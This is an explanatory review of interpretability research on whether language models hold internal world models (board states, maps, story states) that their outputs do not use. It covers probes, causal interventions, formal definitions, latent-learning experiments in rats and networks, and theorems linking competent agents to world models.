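# Do frontier language models contain world models that they do not use?

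## What it means to contain a world model and not use it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A world model is a representation inside such a network from which one can recover the state of some part of the world, such as the pieces on a game board, the layout of a city, or who owns what in a story. In stronger senses of the term, one can also recover how that state will change. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed a similar idea in the 1940s, that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Researchers have argued for years over whether language models contain world models. If they do, a further question is whether their answers and actions depend on them.

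*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes giving GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a toy top and Penny objects that Jack already has one. GPT-3 continued the story with Janet announcing that she would get Jack a top. Later models no longer make this mistake. The mistake alone does not show whether GPT-3 had no representation of what Jack owned or had an accurate one that did not affect its output.

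### Activations, probes, interventions and thinking

To tell these apart, we have to look at the computation between the input text and the output text. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through several dozen layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in each list, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and they differ for every input. The weights are the numbers that stay fixed after training and determine what each layer does.

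A language model predicts the next token from the final layer's activations at the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that what the network has computed about a passage can therefore reach the answer only through the positions after the passage. The model may represent a story accurately at the positions of the story's words without carrying that representation to later positions.

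Many current models also write intermediate text, called thinking or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so all later computation can use a written conclusion just as it can use the original prompt. Thinking can therefore make information available to computation that could not otherwise have used it.

A probe is a simple function that predicts a property of the world from activations. Researchers take texts with known labels, record the activations h at some layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label on new texts. Andreas describes a probe for text adventures that takes the activations and a proposition such as "the door is locked" and predicts whether the proposition is true at that point in the text. The probe has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could compute the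 state of the door from traces of the text in the activations, and would succeed even if the language model had not computed it.

Even a simple probe's accuracy needs a baseline. In one of Andreas's tests, on stories about pouring coloured liquids between beakers, the probe recovered the state of about 75% of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes gives 63%. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference between the two accuracies. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring the probe's reading to reverse when the experimenter edits a text just enough to reverse the right answer.

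This shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activations mid-computation and observing the output. They can erase the direction w that the probe found, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, or swap in the matching component from a run on a different text, which is called activation patching. If the network relies on its representation of the door, changing that representation from "locked" to "unlocked" should change the answer to one that fits an unlocked door.

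### A definition that keeps containing apart from using

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use these tools to define a world model. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose world W is a real living room. A camera, the observation function α, maps the room to an input in a space X, and the network f maps that input to motor commands in a space Y. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into two functions in sequence, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, with the activations Z in between.

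The candidate world model M is a simplified room, say the robot's position on a floor plan. One function, φ₁, goes directly from the real room to the floor plan. Another, g, reads the floor plan off the activations, and is in effect a probe. The network contains the world model if both routes from the room arrive at the same place:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both φ₁ and g must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Without that restriction, the definition would be meaningless, because one could apply any function to the activations and call the output a model of something. In practice, approximate equality has to suffice.

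Whether a system contains a world model does not depend on how well it behaves. A program that predicts the board in tic-tac-toe from a table of all move sequences makes no errors, but Li and colleagues would not say it has a model of the game. Millière and Buckner recount a similar point that the philosopher Ned Block made in 1981, using an imaginary machine that converses like an adult by retrieving replies its programmers wrote in advance.

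Several further conditions exclude trivial cases. One is that the world model must be "learned", meaning that no function as simple as the one that reads it from the activations could compute it directly from the input. Suppose a story reports whether each of two guards turned the key of an unlocked door. One turn locks the door and a second unlocks it, so it ends up locked only if exactly one guard turned the key. Comparing a weighted sum of the two reports with a cut-off cannot determine whether the door is locked, so if a linear probe can recover this from a network's activations, the network has done part of the computation. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so Li and colleagues do not consider a map of cities in a language model's activations to be evidence, on its own, of a learned world model.

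The world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output either. For example, a network trained to classify the sentiment of reviews will represent sentiment, but that representation is not emergent because a simple function can recover it from the output.

Then comes the condition on which everything in the present question turns. The world model is "causal" if some varying aspect of the output follows from M alone. Formally, let h pick out that aspect of the output. There must be a function φ₂ from M such that

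h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

The standard example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the writer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held this neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron did not fully determine the next character, so it was a causal but incomplete model. The two sides of the equation could agree on ordinary inputs by coincidence, so Li and colleagues suggest also testing the equation on activations that no real input produces, which an intervention can create.

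Finally, a world model is "local" if the equations hold only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have local world models at best.

In these terms, an unused world model satisfies the first equation but fails the causal one, because the rest of the network does not use it. This definition covers only the current state of the world, not how it changes. Andreas ranks world models by the questions they can be used to answer, with models of the solar system as examples. A printed map shows sizes and distances. An orrery, a clockwork model turned by a crank, also shows when the planets will next line up. Only a full simulator can show what would happen if Mars and Jupiter changed places. Andreas puts language models somewhere between the map and the orrery when they generate text ordinarily, and higher when they have tools or room to write out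 intermediate steps. Mitchell adds in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that all such models are tools for a user, and that what acts as the user inside a brain or a network remains poorly understood.

### A network that tracks the lock and answers from something else

Li and colleagues sketch how the causal condition can fail. In their example, the internal state has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. The world model is in Z₁, but the remaining layers take only Z₂ as input.

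A tiny network receives a one-sentence story and must answer the question "Can the prisoner leave by the door?" Its internal state is a pair of numbers (z₁, z₂). z₁ is +1 if the door is locked and −1 if it is not, and z₂ is +1 if the story mentions a key and −1 if it does not. The output layer computes the score 0·z₁ + 2·z₂, and the network answers "yes" when the score is positive.

| Story | (z₁, z₂) | Right answer | Probe on z₁ | Score | Network's answer | Answer after flipping z₁ |
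|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard locks the door and pockets the key. | (+1, +1) | no | locked | +2 | yes | yes |
| The guard bolts the door. | (+1, −1) | no | locked | −2 | no | no |
| The guard unlocks the door with a key. | (−1, +1) | yes | unlocked | +2 | yes | yes |
| The guard leaves the door unlocked. | (−1, −1) | yes | unlocked | −2 | no | no |

The probe scores 100%, while the network scores 50%, which is chance. Flipping z₁ changes none of the network's answers, while flipping z₂ changes all of them. No function φ₂ from lock to answer exists, because the network gives different answers for the two locked doors. The probe is as simple as a probe can be, since it reads a single coordinate. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, reports a common belief that a linear probe reveals features the network itself uses, but the toy network is a counterexample.

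*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) expresses such a gap as a ratio. It defines available information as the mutual information between the true value and the internal state, and used information as the mutual information between the true value and the output. Routing efficiency is used information divided by available information. In the toy example, the internal state carries one bit about the lock, but the answer carries none because "yes" is equally frequent for locked and unlocked doors, so the efficiency is 0. A ratio also allows for partial use, and Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks mix a world model with assorted rules of thumb. But routing efficiency does not measure accuracy, so a network that said "yes" exactly when the door was locked would get every answer wrong and still have an efficiency of 1.

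Something close to the toy example occurs in trained networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, yet erasing that information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, against about one point for blocking a random connection. So the networks produced the answer by attending to the matching bracket and did not need the decoded depth. However, other interventions indicated that the geometry encoding depth helps direct attention, so "unused" may be too strong a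 word for it.

Barez and colleagues warn that interventions can mislead in a more general way. Suppose the toy network kept a copy of the lock's state in a third number, z₃, and the output layer used the copy. Flipping z₁ would still not change the output, even though the network was using the lock's state. A failed intervention is evidence only that the network doesn't use one representation in one place. Before calling the whole world model unused, researchers also have to rule out copies and alternative routes. Erasing a representation may also leave traces of it or damage neighbouring information.

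Whether a network uses information also depends on what counts as its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with a label that is either 0 or 1. When the label is 0, the network's scores for the two possible answers are 0 and −2. When it is 1, they are 0 and −1. The second score identifies the label exactly, but the first answer scores higher both times, so the network appears to ignore the label if we look only at which answer wins. If the network instead sampled its answer from the probabilities these scores imply, it would give the second answer 12% of the time when the label is 0 and 27% of the time when it is 1.

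### Inert, deployable, and four networks with the same answers

The terms used here come from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026). A representation is deployable for a given context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context. Otherwise it is inert for that context, even if a probe can decode it. It is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. For example, a representation of the lock that forms while a model reads the story is deployable if it shapes the story's next sentence. It is flexibly deployable if it also shapes the answer to a later question about fire exits.

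Lepori and colleagues hold that an inert set of representations is not a world model formed from the prompt, because a world model should support more than look-up. By that definition, an "unused world model" is a contradiction in terms. Li and colleagues treat causality as a separate condition, and only under a definition like theirs can we ask how common unused world models are. Flexible use may well be the exception. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) summarises a paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that a privileged set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of a model's processing is not.

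An observer who sees only the four stories and the answers "yes, no, yes, no" cannot tell what computation produced the answers. If the score is a·z₁ + 2·z₂, at least four networks with different values of a give those answers.

| Network | Weight a on the lock | Probe accuracy | Correct by default | Correct after the instruction "first check the door" | Effect of flipping z₁ by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
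| No world model | no z₁ exists | 50% | 50% | 50% | nothing to flip |
| Present but inert | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | none |
| Used only when elicited | 0, or −3 after the instruction | 100% | 50% | 100% | none |
| Used badly | −1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | score moves by 2, answers stay the same |

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a language model does not show by default, through methods such as a better prompt, more thinking, tools, or further training on examples. Whether a world model counts as inert or as needing elicitation depends on how hard researchers have tried to elicit it, since an eleventh prompt may work after ten have failed. Further training raises the opposite problem, because it may teach the ability instead of uncovering it.

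In the last network, the lock moves the score in the right direction, but too little to outweigh the key. A network can also use information in the wrong direction. Laubrock found signs of this in models with public weights, borrowing a distinction between missing, unused and misused cues from the psychology of judgement. Probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. If a ranking is reliably worse than chance, the answers must carry some information about authorship. The ranking might still come from another, misleading cue, while the accurate representation goes unused.

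Laubrock also reports a case that looks like elicitation through training. In every model, probes could decode almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true. Several models still answered such questions poorly until the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant fixed the problem.

### Weights, activations, and simulations that stay unwritten

The evidence that can reveal unused knowledge depends on where that knowledge is. Some of it is in the weights. For example, a model may have learned during training that a certain make of lock always opens from the inside, but fail to retrieve this when a question about the prisoner requires it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses "empty shelves" for facts that a model never stored and "lost keys" for facts that it stored but cannot reach. Researchers look for lost keys mainly by asking the same question in several ways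 and checking whether any version gets the model to produce the fact.

A state computed in the activations, by contrast, concerns this door in this story and exists only while the model processes this prompt. Researchers can probe it and intervene on it directly.

A model may also fail to use a simulation that it could write out. Suppose the guard turns the key every seven minutes from noon, and someone asks whether the door is locked at 12:50. A model may be able to list the turns and reach the right answer, yet guess immediately instead. A probe might find nothing when the model guesses, because the network has not computed the state of the lock at 12:50. The model has a procedure for building that state but does not use it. Li and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because no layer yet contains anything that maps onto the answer. The person who asked still gets the same wrong reply,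 and letting the model think first may be enough to fix it.

### Unused for which task, and in which models

Inertness is defined relative to a context, so a claim that a world model is unused has to name the task. The number z₁ is idle when the question is whether the prisoner can leave, but other weights might use it if the question were "What did the guard do to the door?" Lepori and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, which could use a layout learned from the prompt to continue a sequence but struggled when a separate problem required that layout. The right answer must also depend on the state in question. It is not a defect if a representation of the door's colour has no influence on a question about the lock. Tests cover a limited number of tasks, so they can show that a model fails to use a representation in those tasks, but not that it never uses it.

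"Frontier" restricts the question to the most capable general-purpose models available at the time of a study. This group changes quickly. In February 2026, Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as frontier models, and newer models have since overtaken both. Outside researchers can rarely record the activations of such systems. Lepori and colleagues could not, so they asked the models to describe the layout in words. Most evidence from probes and interventions therefore comes from smaller models with public weights, or from models whose own developers publish the work, while the evidence on frontier models is largely behavioural.

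"Practically relevant" tasks are the kind people give deployed models, such as answering questions, writing code, giving advice, or carrying out steps on a computer as an agent. Tasks on bracket strings don't qualify, though they can show that a network may carry a decodable representation its answers don't need, and sometimes by what mechanism. But we can't use a rate measured on bracket strings to estimate how often a model that gives medical advice represents the patient's situation correctly and answers as if it did not.

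## Theoretical reasons to expect unused world models, and reasons not to

The definitions allow for unused world models but don't determine whether training should produce many or few. The next-word training objective gives some reason to expect many. But a network has limited room for structures it doesn't use, and it may never form a world model if rules of thumb predict text well enough.

### What next-word training rewards

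During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a real text. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The case for expecting unused world models starts from this procedure:

1. Training favours changes to the weights that improve predictions on the training texts.
2. It therefore rewards a representation of the world in the contexts where that representation improves predictions.
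3. To use the same representation in another context, the network needs further machinery, which carries the information to where the answer forms and turns it into the right words.
4. If the training texts never pair the representation with that other context, training gives no signal to build the machinery.
5. So a network can hold an accurate representation and fail to use it in the other context.

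Suppose the training texts include thousands of prison stories but no questions about fire safety in prisons. Training then rewards the network for tracking which doors are locked when it continues a story, but not for using that information when someone asks about fire exits.

Premise 3 is the weak point, because a network may already have general machinery that answers any question about a story, in which case the fire-exit question would require no new machinery. Premise 4 is also less secure for frontier models than for small ones, since most questions closely resemble something in a frontier model's training data. The argument shows that a network can encode information without using it, but how often this happens depends on how much machinery the network shares between contexts.

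Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) observed such a separation in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They reused Lepori and colleagues' task, in which a model has to use a layout it learned from the prompt, and found that worked demonstrations from other layouts improved accuracy. Probes recovered the layout equally well with and without the demonstrations, but erasing it did more damage when the demonstrations were there. The demonstrations therefore increased the models' use of their representation of the layout without improving the representation. Since the demonstrations changed no weights, the models already had machinery that could read the representation, and the prompt affected whether they used it. This counts against a strong version of the argument, in which that machinery would be missing.

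### Rats that learned a maze before they had a reason to

Psychologists studied a similar gap between knowledge and performance in the 1920s and 1930s. Early behaviourists equated learning with a change in behaviour, and many thought it required reinforcement, such as food. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik challenged both ideas in a 1930 experiment, which Ormrod (2008) describes in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*.

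Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze every day and counted wrong turns. The first group found food at the end each time and the second never did. The third found none for ten days and then found food from day 11 onwards. Once the food appeared, these rats matched and then outperformed the first group. If learning required food, the third group should have started on day 11 roughly where the first group had started on day 1. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along, and that reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned. Psychologists call this latent learning.

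A later experiment suggests that rats can also apply such knowledge in new ways, so their map is flexibly deployable in the terms used here. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues blocked the alley that had led rats to food and offered 18 others. The most common choice was an alley that pointed towards where the food had been. Few rats chose the alleys next to the blocked one, which they would have favoured if they were simply repeating a response to a similar sight.

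The 1930 experiment is a precedent for knowledge that has little effect on behaviour until a new task requires it. Because the rats lacked a motive rather than an ability, it doesn't show that knowledge can stay unused when a task requires it. The separation between knowledge and behaviour was also incomplete. Both unrewarded groups made somewhat fewer errors over the first ten days, so either the knowledge already affected their behaviour or something other than food was rewarding them. And because the experimenters inferred the map from later performance, they could not have distinguished a rat that never used its map from one that had learned nothing.

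### Networks that can recite a code but not write in it

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, apply the idea to neural networks and argue that networks mostly lack the rats' ability. In their setup, a network trains on a text x, a question t about it and the answer f(x, t). The answer to another question, t′, is also implicit in x. The network may be able to answer t′ when x is in its prompt. But training on t puts "no direct pressure" on the weights to store the information needed to answer t′, so the network will often fail to answer t′ without x in the prompt. The best-known example is failure on questions that reverse a learned fact.

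A cleaner test used 4,096 artificial codes. Each code replaces 40 input symbols with symbols drawn from a set of 128. Some training documents defined a code by listing its pairs, others showed a message in that code, and others did both. For some codes, certain pairs appeared in the definitions but never in an encoded message. After training, the network could recite the definitions, including those pairs. It could also encode messages with those pairs when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those pairs.

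The network therefore had the information in its weights and a working procedure for applying it, but it did not combine the two. When the experimenters put a relevant training document into the prompt, alongside irrelevant ones, the network encoded the messages well. But networks whose training documents never required them to use one part of a document to complete another reached only about 6% on the code test, even with the right document in the prompt. This supports premise 3 above, since the ability to use information had to be trained separately from the information itself.

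A maze experiment came closer to Tolman's. Each maze held 20 objects, and 15 of them were targets during training. The agents passed the other five many times without ever having to find them. One version of the training also required the agents to reconstruct what they saw, so they could not ignore these five objects. The agents were still much worse at navigating to them than to the trained targets, and supplying records of earlier episodes closed only part of the gap.

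These networks were trained from scratch on artificial data, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that networks never generalise in this way. In a dataset with more natural text, where similar things tended to share properties, even the networks without retrieval inferred many reversed facts fairly well. Weakening this pattern lowered their scores. Ordinary text has many such patterns, so the near-zero scores on codes probably overstate the problem for a frontier model. A model that thinks before it answers might also recite the definition first, putting it into its own prompt.

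### Crowding out and rules of thumb

An argument from limited capacity points the other way:

1. A network has limited capacity, and every representation takes up some of it.
2. Training tends to give capacity to whatever improves predictions.
3. A structure that no task uses improves no predictions.
4. So training should crowd out unused structures.

The conclusion follows only for a structure that no task uses, and few world models in a language model fit that description, because stating a fact is itself a task for a language model. A map of Paris that helps a model complete guidebooks will persist even if the model doesn't use it to plan deliveries. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues retained the code definitions because the training texts included them, although no message required some of the pairs they contained. Nesting depth could also be decoded from the bracket networks of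 Sharma and colleagues, which suggests that crowding out can be incomplete.

The other argument is that a world model may never form:

1. Training rewards accurate predictions regardless of how the network makes them.
2. In many domains, local rules of thumb predict the next word almost as well as a world model would.
3. Such rules are often easier to learn.
4. So a network may learn the rules and form no world model.

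If prisoners stay inside in nine stories out of ten, a network that always predicts this will be right 90% of the time without tracking locks. Tracking them would still reduce its error on the tenth story, and a larger network has more capacity to do so, so this reason to doubt that networks learn world models is probably weaker for frontier models than for small ones. Generalisation tests show that some networks do rely on such rules. Where this happens, an error that looks like a failure to use a world model occurs because the network doesn't have one, so elicitation will not recover it.

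### Competence across many goals requires a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks took this line of thought to its extreme, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a limit on what an agent can achieve without them.

Their theorem concerns world models in the stronger sense, which covers how the world changes. The environment has a finite number of states. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, which leads to state s′ with probability P. These probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent can see the full state, it has at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such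 sequences. The theorem allows for imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal with up to n subgoals, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

The theorem states that anyone who can observe how such an agent acts under different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

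In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a worn lock opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent will make ten attempts. The experimenter gives it the goal "the lock opens either at most r times or more than r times", and the agent must commit to one side at the start. With r = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses it. With r = 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the lock opens on roughly 64% to 74% of attempts. A hundred attempts would narrow the range to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens the range.

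For an event with a probability of 0.5, the bound on the error works out as follows.

| Longest goals, n | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 steps | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Longer goals can therefore make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of a thousand steps must still have an accurate model. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at 101 steps and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a competent agent need not know how likely a rare accident is.

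Real agents tend to do well on some goals and fail others completely, which violates the assumption about failure rates. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals every time, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

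None of this implies that a less competent system has a world model. At n = 1 the bound gives no information. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs to know which action is most likely to reach it, but not how likely, so its choices can be optimal without revealing the probabilities. The first theorem also doesn't cover the goal of predicting the next word of a text, so it doesn't apply to a language model merely because the model predicts text well. It would apply to a language model acting as an agent if that agent met the conditions. One of those conditions, full observation, rarely holds outside games, although a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims a similar result without it.

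The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent uses its world model on every task. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains a model, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose, such as planning. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only n of the composite goals. Such an agent must hold enough information to succeed, in principle, at any other goal in the same environment, but it could still fail at all of them, leaving its world model unused on most tasks.

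The method can also miss a world model, because it infers the model from the agent's choices and can find only knowledge that affects them. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might learn a world model and still perform badly because it plans poorly. Their method might then recover nothing, while a probe of the activations could find the model. The theorem therefore cannot rule out unused world models in incompetent agents. Even for competent agents, it guarantees only that some choices reflect the model.

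### The older regulator theorem

The claim that successful control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices or organisms that keep some part of the world steady. They concluded that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning the two have the same structure.

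Richens and colleagues object that the proof establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator must always respond to a given state in the same way if it makes its environment as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby then interpret this fixed response as a model. But the response can be the same in every state. For example, a guard who bolts a door every hour, whatever has happened, may keep it perfectly secure while knowing nothing about who has tried to open it. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

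Two recent papers prove more rigorous versions of the theorem, with weaker conclusions. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The proof doesn't show that the regulator must have that model, and the environment can even be one the observer has imagined. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures success by how much more compressible the regulated outcome is with the regulator than without it, and concludes that a successful regulator must share information with the world.

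Shared information falls far short of a usable map. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is more informative because its agent has to handle many goals. An agent that always responds the same way can satisfy one goal, but it cannot win bets on both sides of every threshold.

### One network with two sets of rules

A large language model contains many world models, and some of them conflict. For example, the same words can describe a move in chess or in draughts, so the network must also select the right model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied this selection in small networks trained on variants of Othello. In ordinary Othello, a player traps a line of enemy pieces between two of their own and flips them all. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost trapped pieces flip. The same opening moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards.

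The researchers trained eight-layer networks on lists of moves, half from each game, without labels identifying the game. The networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both games and represented the two boards in largely the same way. Directions that a probe had found for one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own directions. The two representations differed mainly on squares where the rules were likely to produce different pieces. This sharing weakens the training-incentive argument, because what the networks learned for one game also worked for the other.

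A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers determined which rules the network followed. When the researchers pushed activations in the fifth layer towards NoMidFlip, the network predicted more moves that fit NoMidFlip, but probes recovered the NoMidFlip board about as accurately as before. The push therefore changed which board the network used but barely changed the boards themselves. In another test, the researchers used openings that fitted both games, and the network divided its probability almost evenly between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Steering the whole circuit could raise ordinary Othello's share from 48% to 68% or lower it to 1%.

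Switching the circuit off lowered the probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A failure to select the right world model could therefore go unnoticed in average scores and show up only in the rare cases where the world models make different predictions.

The result was different for DelFlank, a variant in which trapped pieces disappear and a player may move next to any piece of their own. Its games soon become illegal in ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still fit both sets of rules at move 10. On longer sequences that fit both, tracking a DelFlank board would have been of almost no use to the network. Probes in the fifth layer recovered that board with about 67% accuracy, compared with 99% for the ordinary board. Some of that 67% may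 come from squares where the two boards agree.

The network still represented the DelFlank board in normal DelFlank games, but it had stopped doing so in contexts where the board was not useful during training. So although this resembles crowding out, the network had not lost the ability to represent the board. The same incentive that leaves a representation unused in a new context can also prevent it from forming there, so fully formed but unused representations should be rarer than the training-incentive argument alone would suggest.

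Steering the second layer towards DelFlank partly recovered the suppressed board. It raised the probe's accuracy in the fifth layer from 67% to 77% and shifted the predictions strongly towards DelFlank moves, especially early in the game. Steering the fifth layer itself had almost no effect on the predictions, so a researcher who had intervened only there would have wrongly concluded that the network could not be steered towards DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games in one small architecture, so the layers involved are unlikely to carry over to a frontier model.

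## Reading world states from activations and testing whether they matter

*MetaOthello* built on an older experiment in which researchers decoded the state of a game from a network's activations, then edited that state to see whether the network's moves changed. But a probe may recover a map from little more than word associations, and an edit may fail to change a network's output even when the network relies on the edited state.

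### A board recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of moves such as C5 or D6, and the network had to predict a legal next move without seeing a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, whose training games never began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

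The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% when they were trained on an untrained network's activations. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the untrained network's activations. The network therefore seemed to represent the board, but not in a form that a linear probe could read.

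Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc switches category every turn. Earlier probes had tested for colour instead. In the same network, linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes for colour. A researcher who had tried only linear colour probes would have concluded that the network had no accurate representation of the board, and would have attributed its rare illegal moves to a missing world model.

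The finding doesn't depend on one small architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. But all these models had to predict Othello moves, and tracking the board directly improves those predictions. Training on general text puts less pressure on a model to track any particular state so precisely.

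### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models with public weights, encode locations and dates. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and smaller sets of places in the United States, places in New York City, artworks and news headlines. They gave each name or headline to the models, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for the places and a date for everything else.

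The probes' scores are R² values, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On names not used to train the probes, the largest model reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for year of death. The smallest reached 0.88 and 0.79. Scores were much lower for places in New York City, at 0.36 even in the largest model. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

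Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its training labels where each country lies, and the map would be in the probe instead of the model. To test this, they trained probes with a whole country left out. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out the country raised this error from about 0.07 to 0.16 or 0.17, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence of a map in the model.

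They also wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations underlie a broader causal world model. They did make some small interventions on single neurons. Holding a date-sensitive neuron in the 7-billion-weight model at different values changed the decade the model predicted for the release of a famous song, film or book. Setting a place-sensitive neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These tests show that some neurons aligned with the decoded directions affect predictions, but not that the model uses a map when, say, someone asks which of two towns is closer to a third.

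### The same probes on fixed word vectors

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg declined to count a map of cities as a learned world model because word counts already contain rough geography. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much geography they contain, using static word vectors as a control. These vectors give each word one fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. Barenholtz ran the same kind of linear probe on these vectors, using Gurnee and Tegmark's names and their split into training and test items.

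The word vectors recovered place coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2. For year of death, the R² was 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. Among the associations behind these results, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Together, such words provide a good deal of information about which part of the world a name belongs to, although none of them gives a coordinate.

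Llama-2 still did much better, so Barenholtz examined what made up the extra accuracy. Most of the variation in coordinates is between countries. Guessing that each place is at the average position for its country would give an R² of about 0.96. For year of death, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a model can order places within a country or people within a century.

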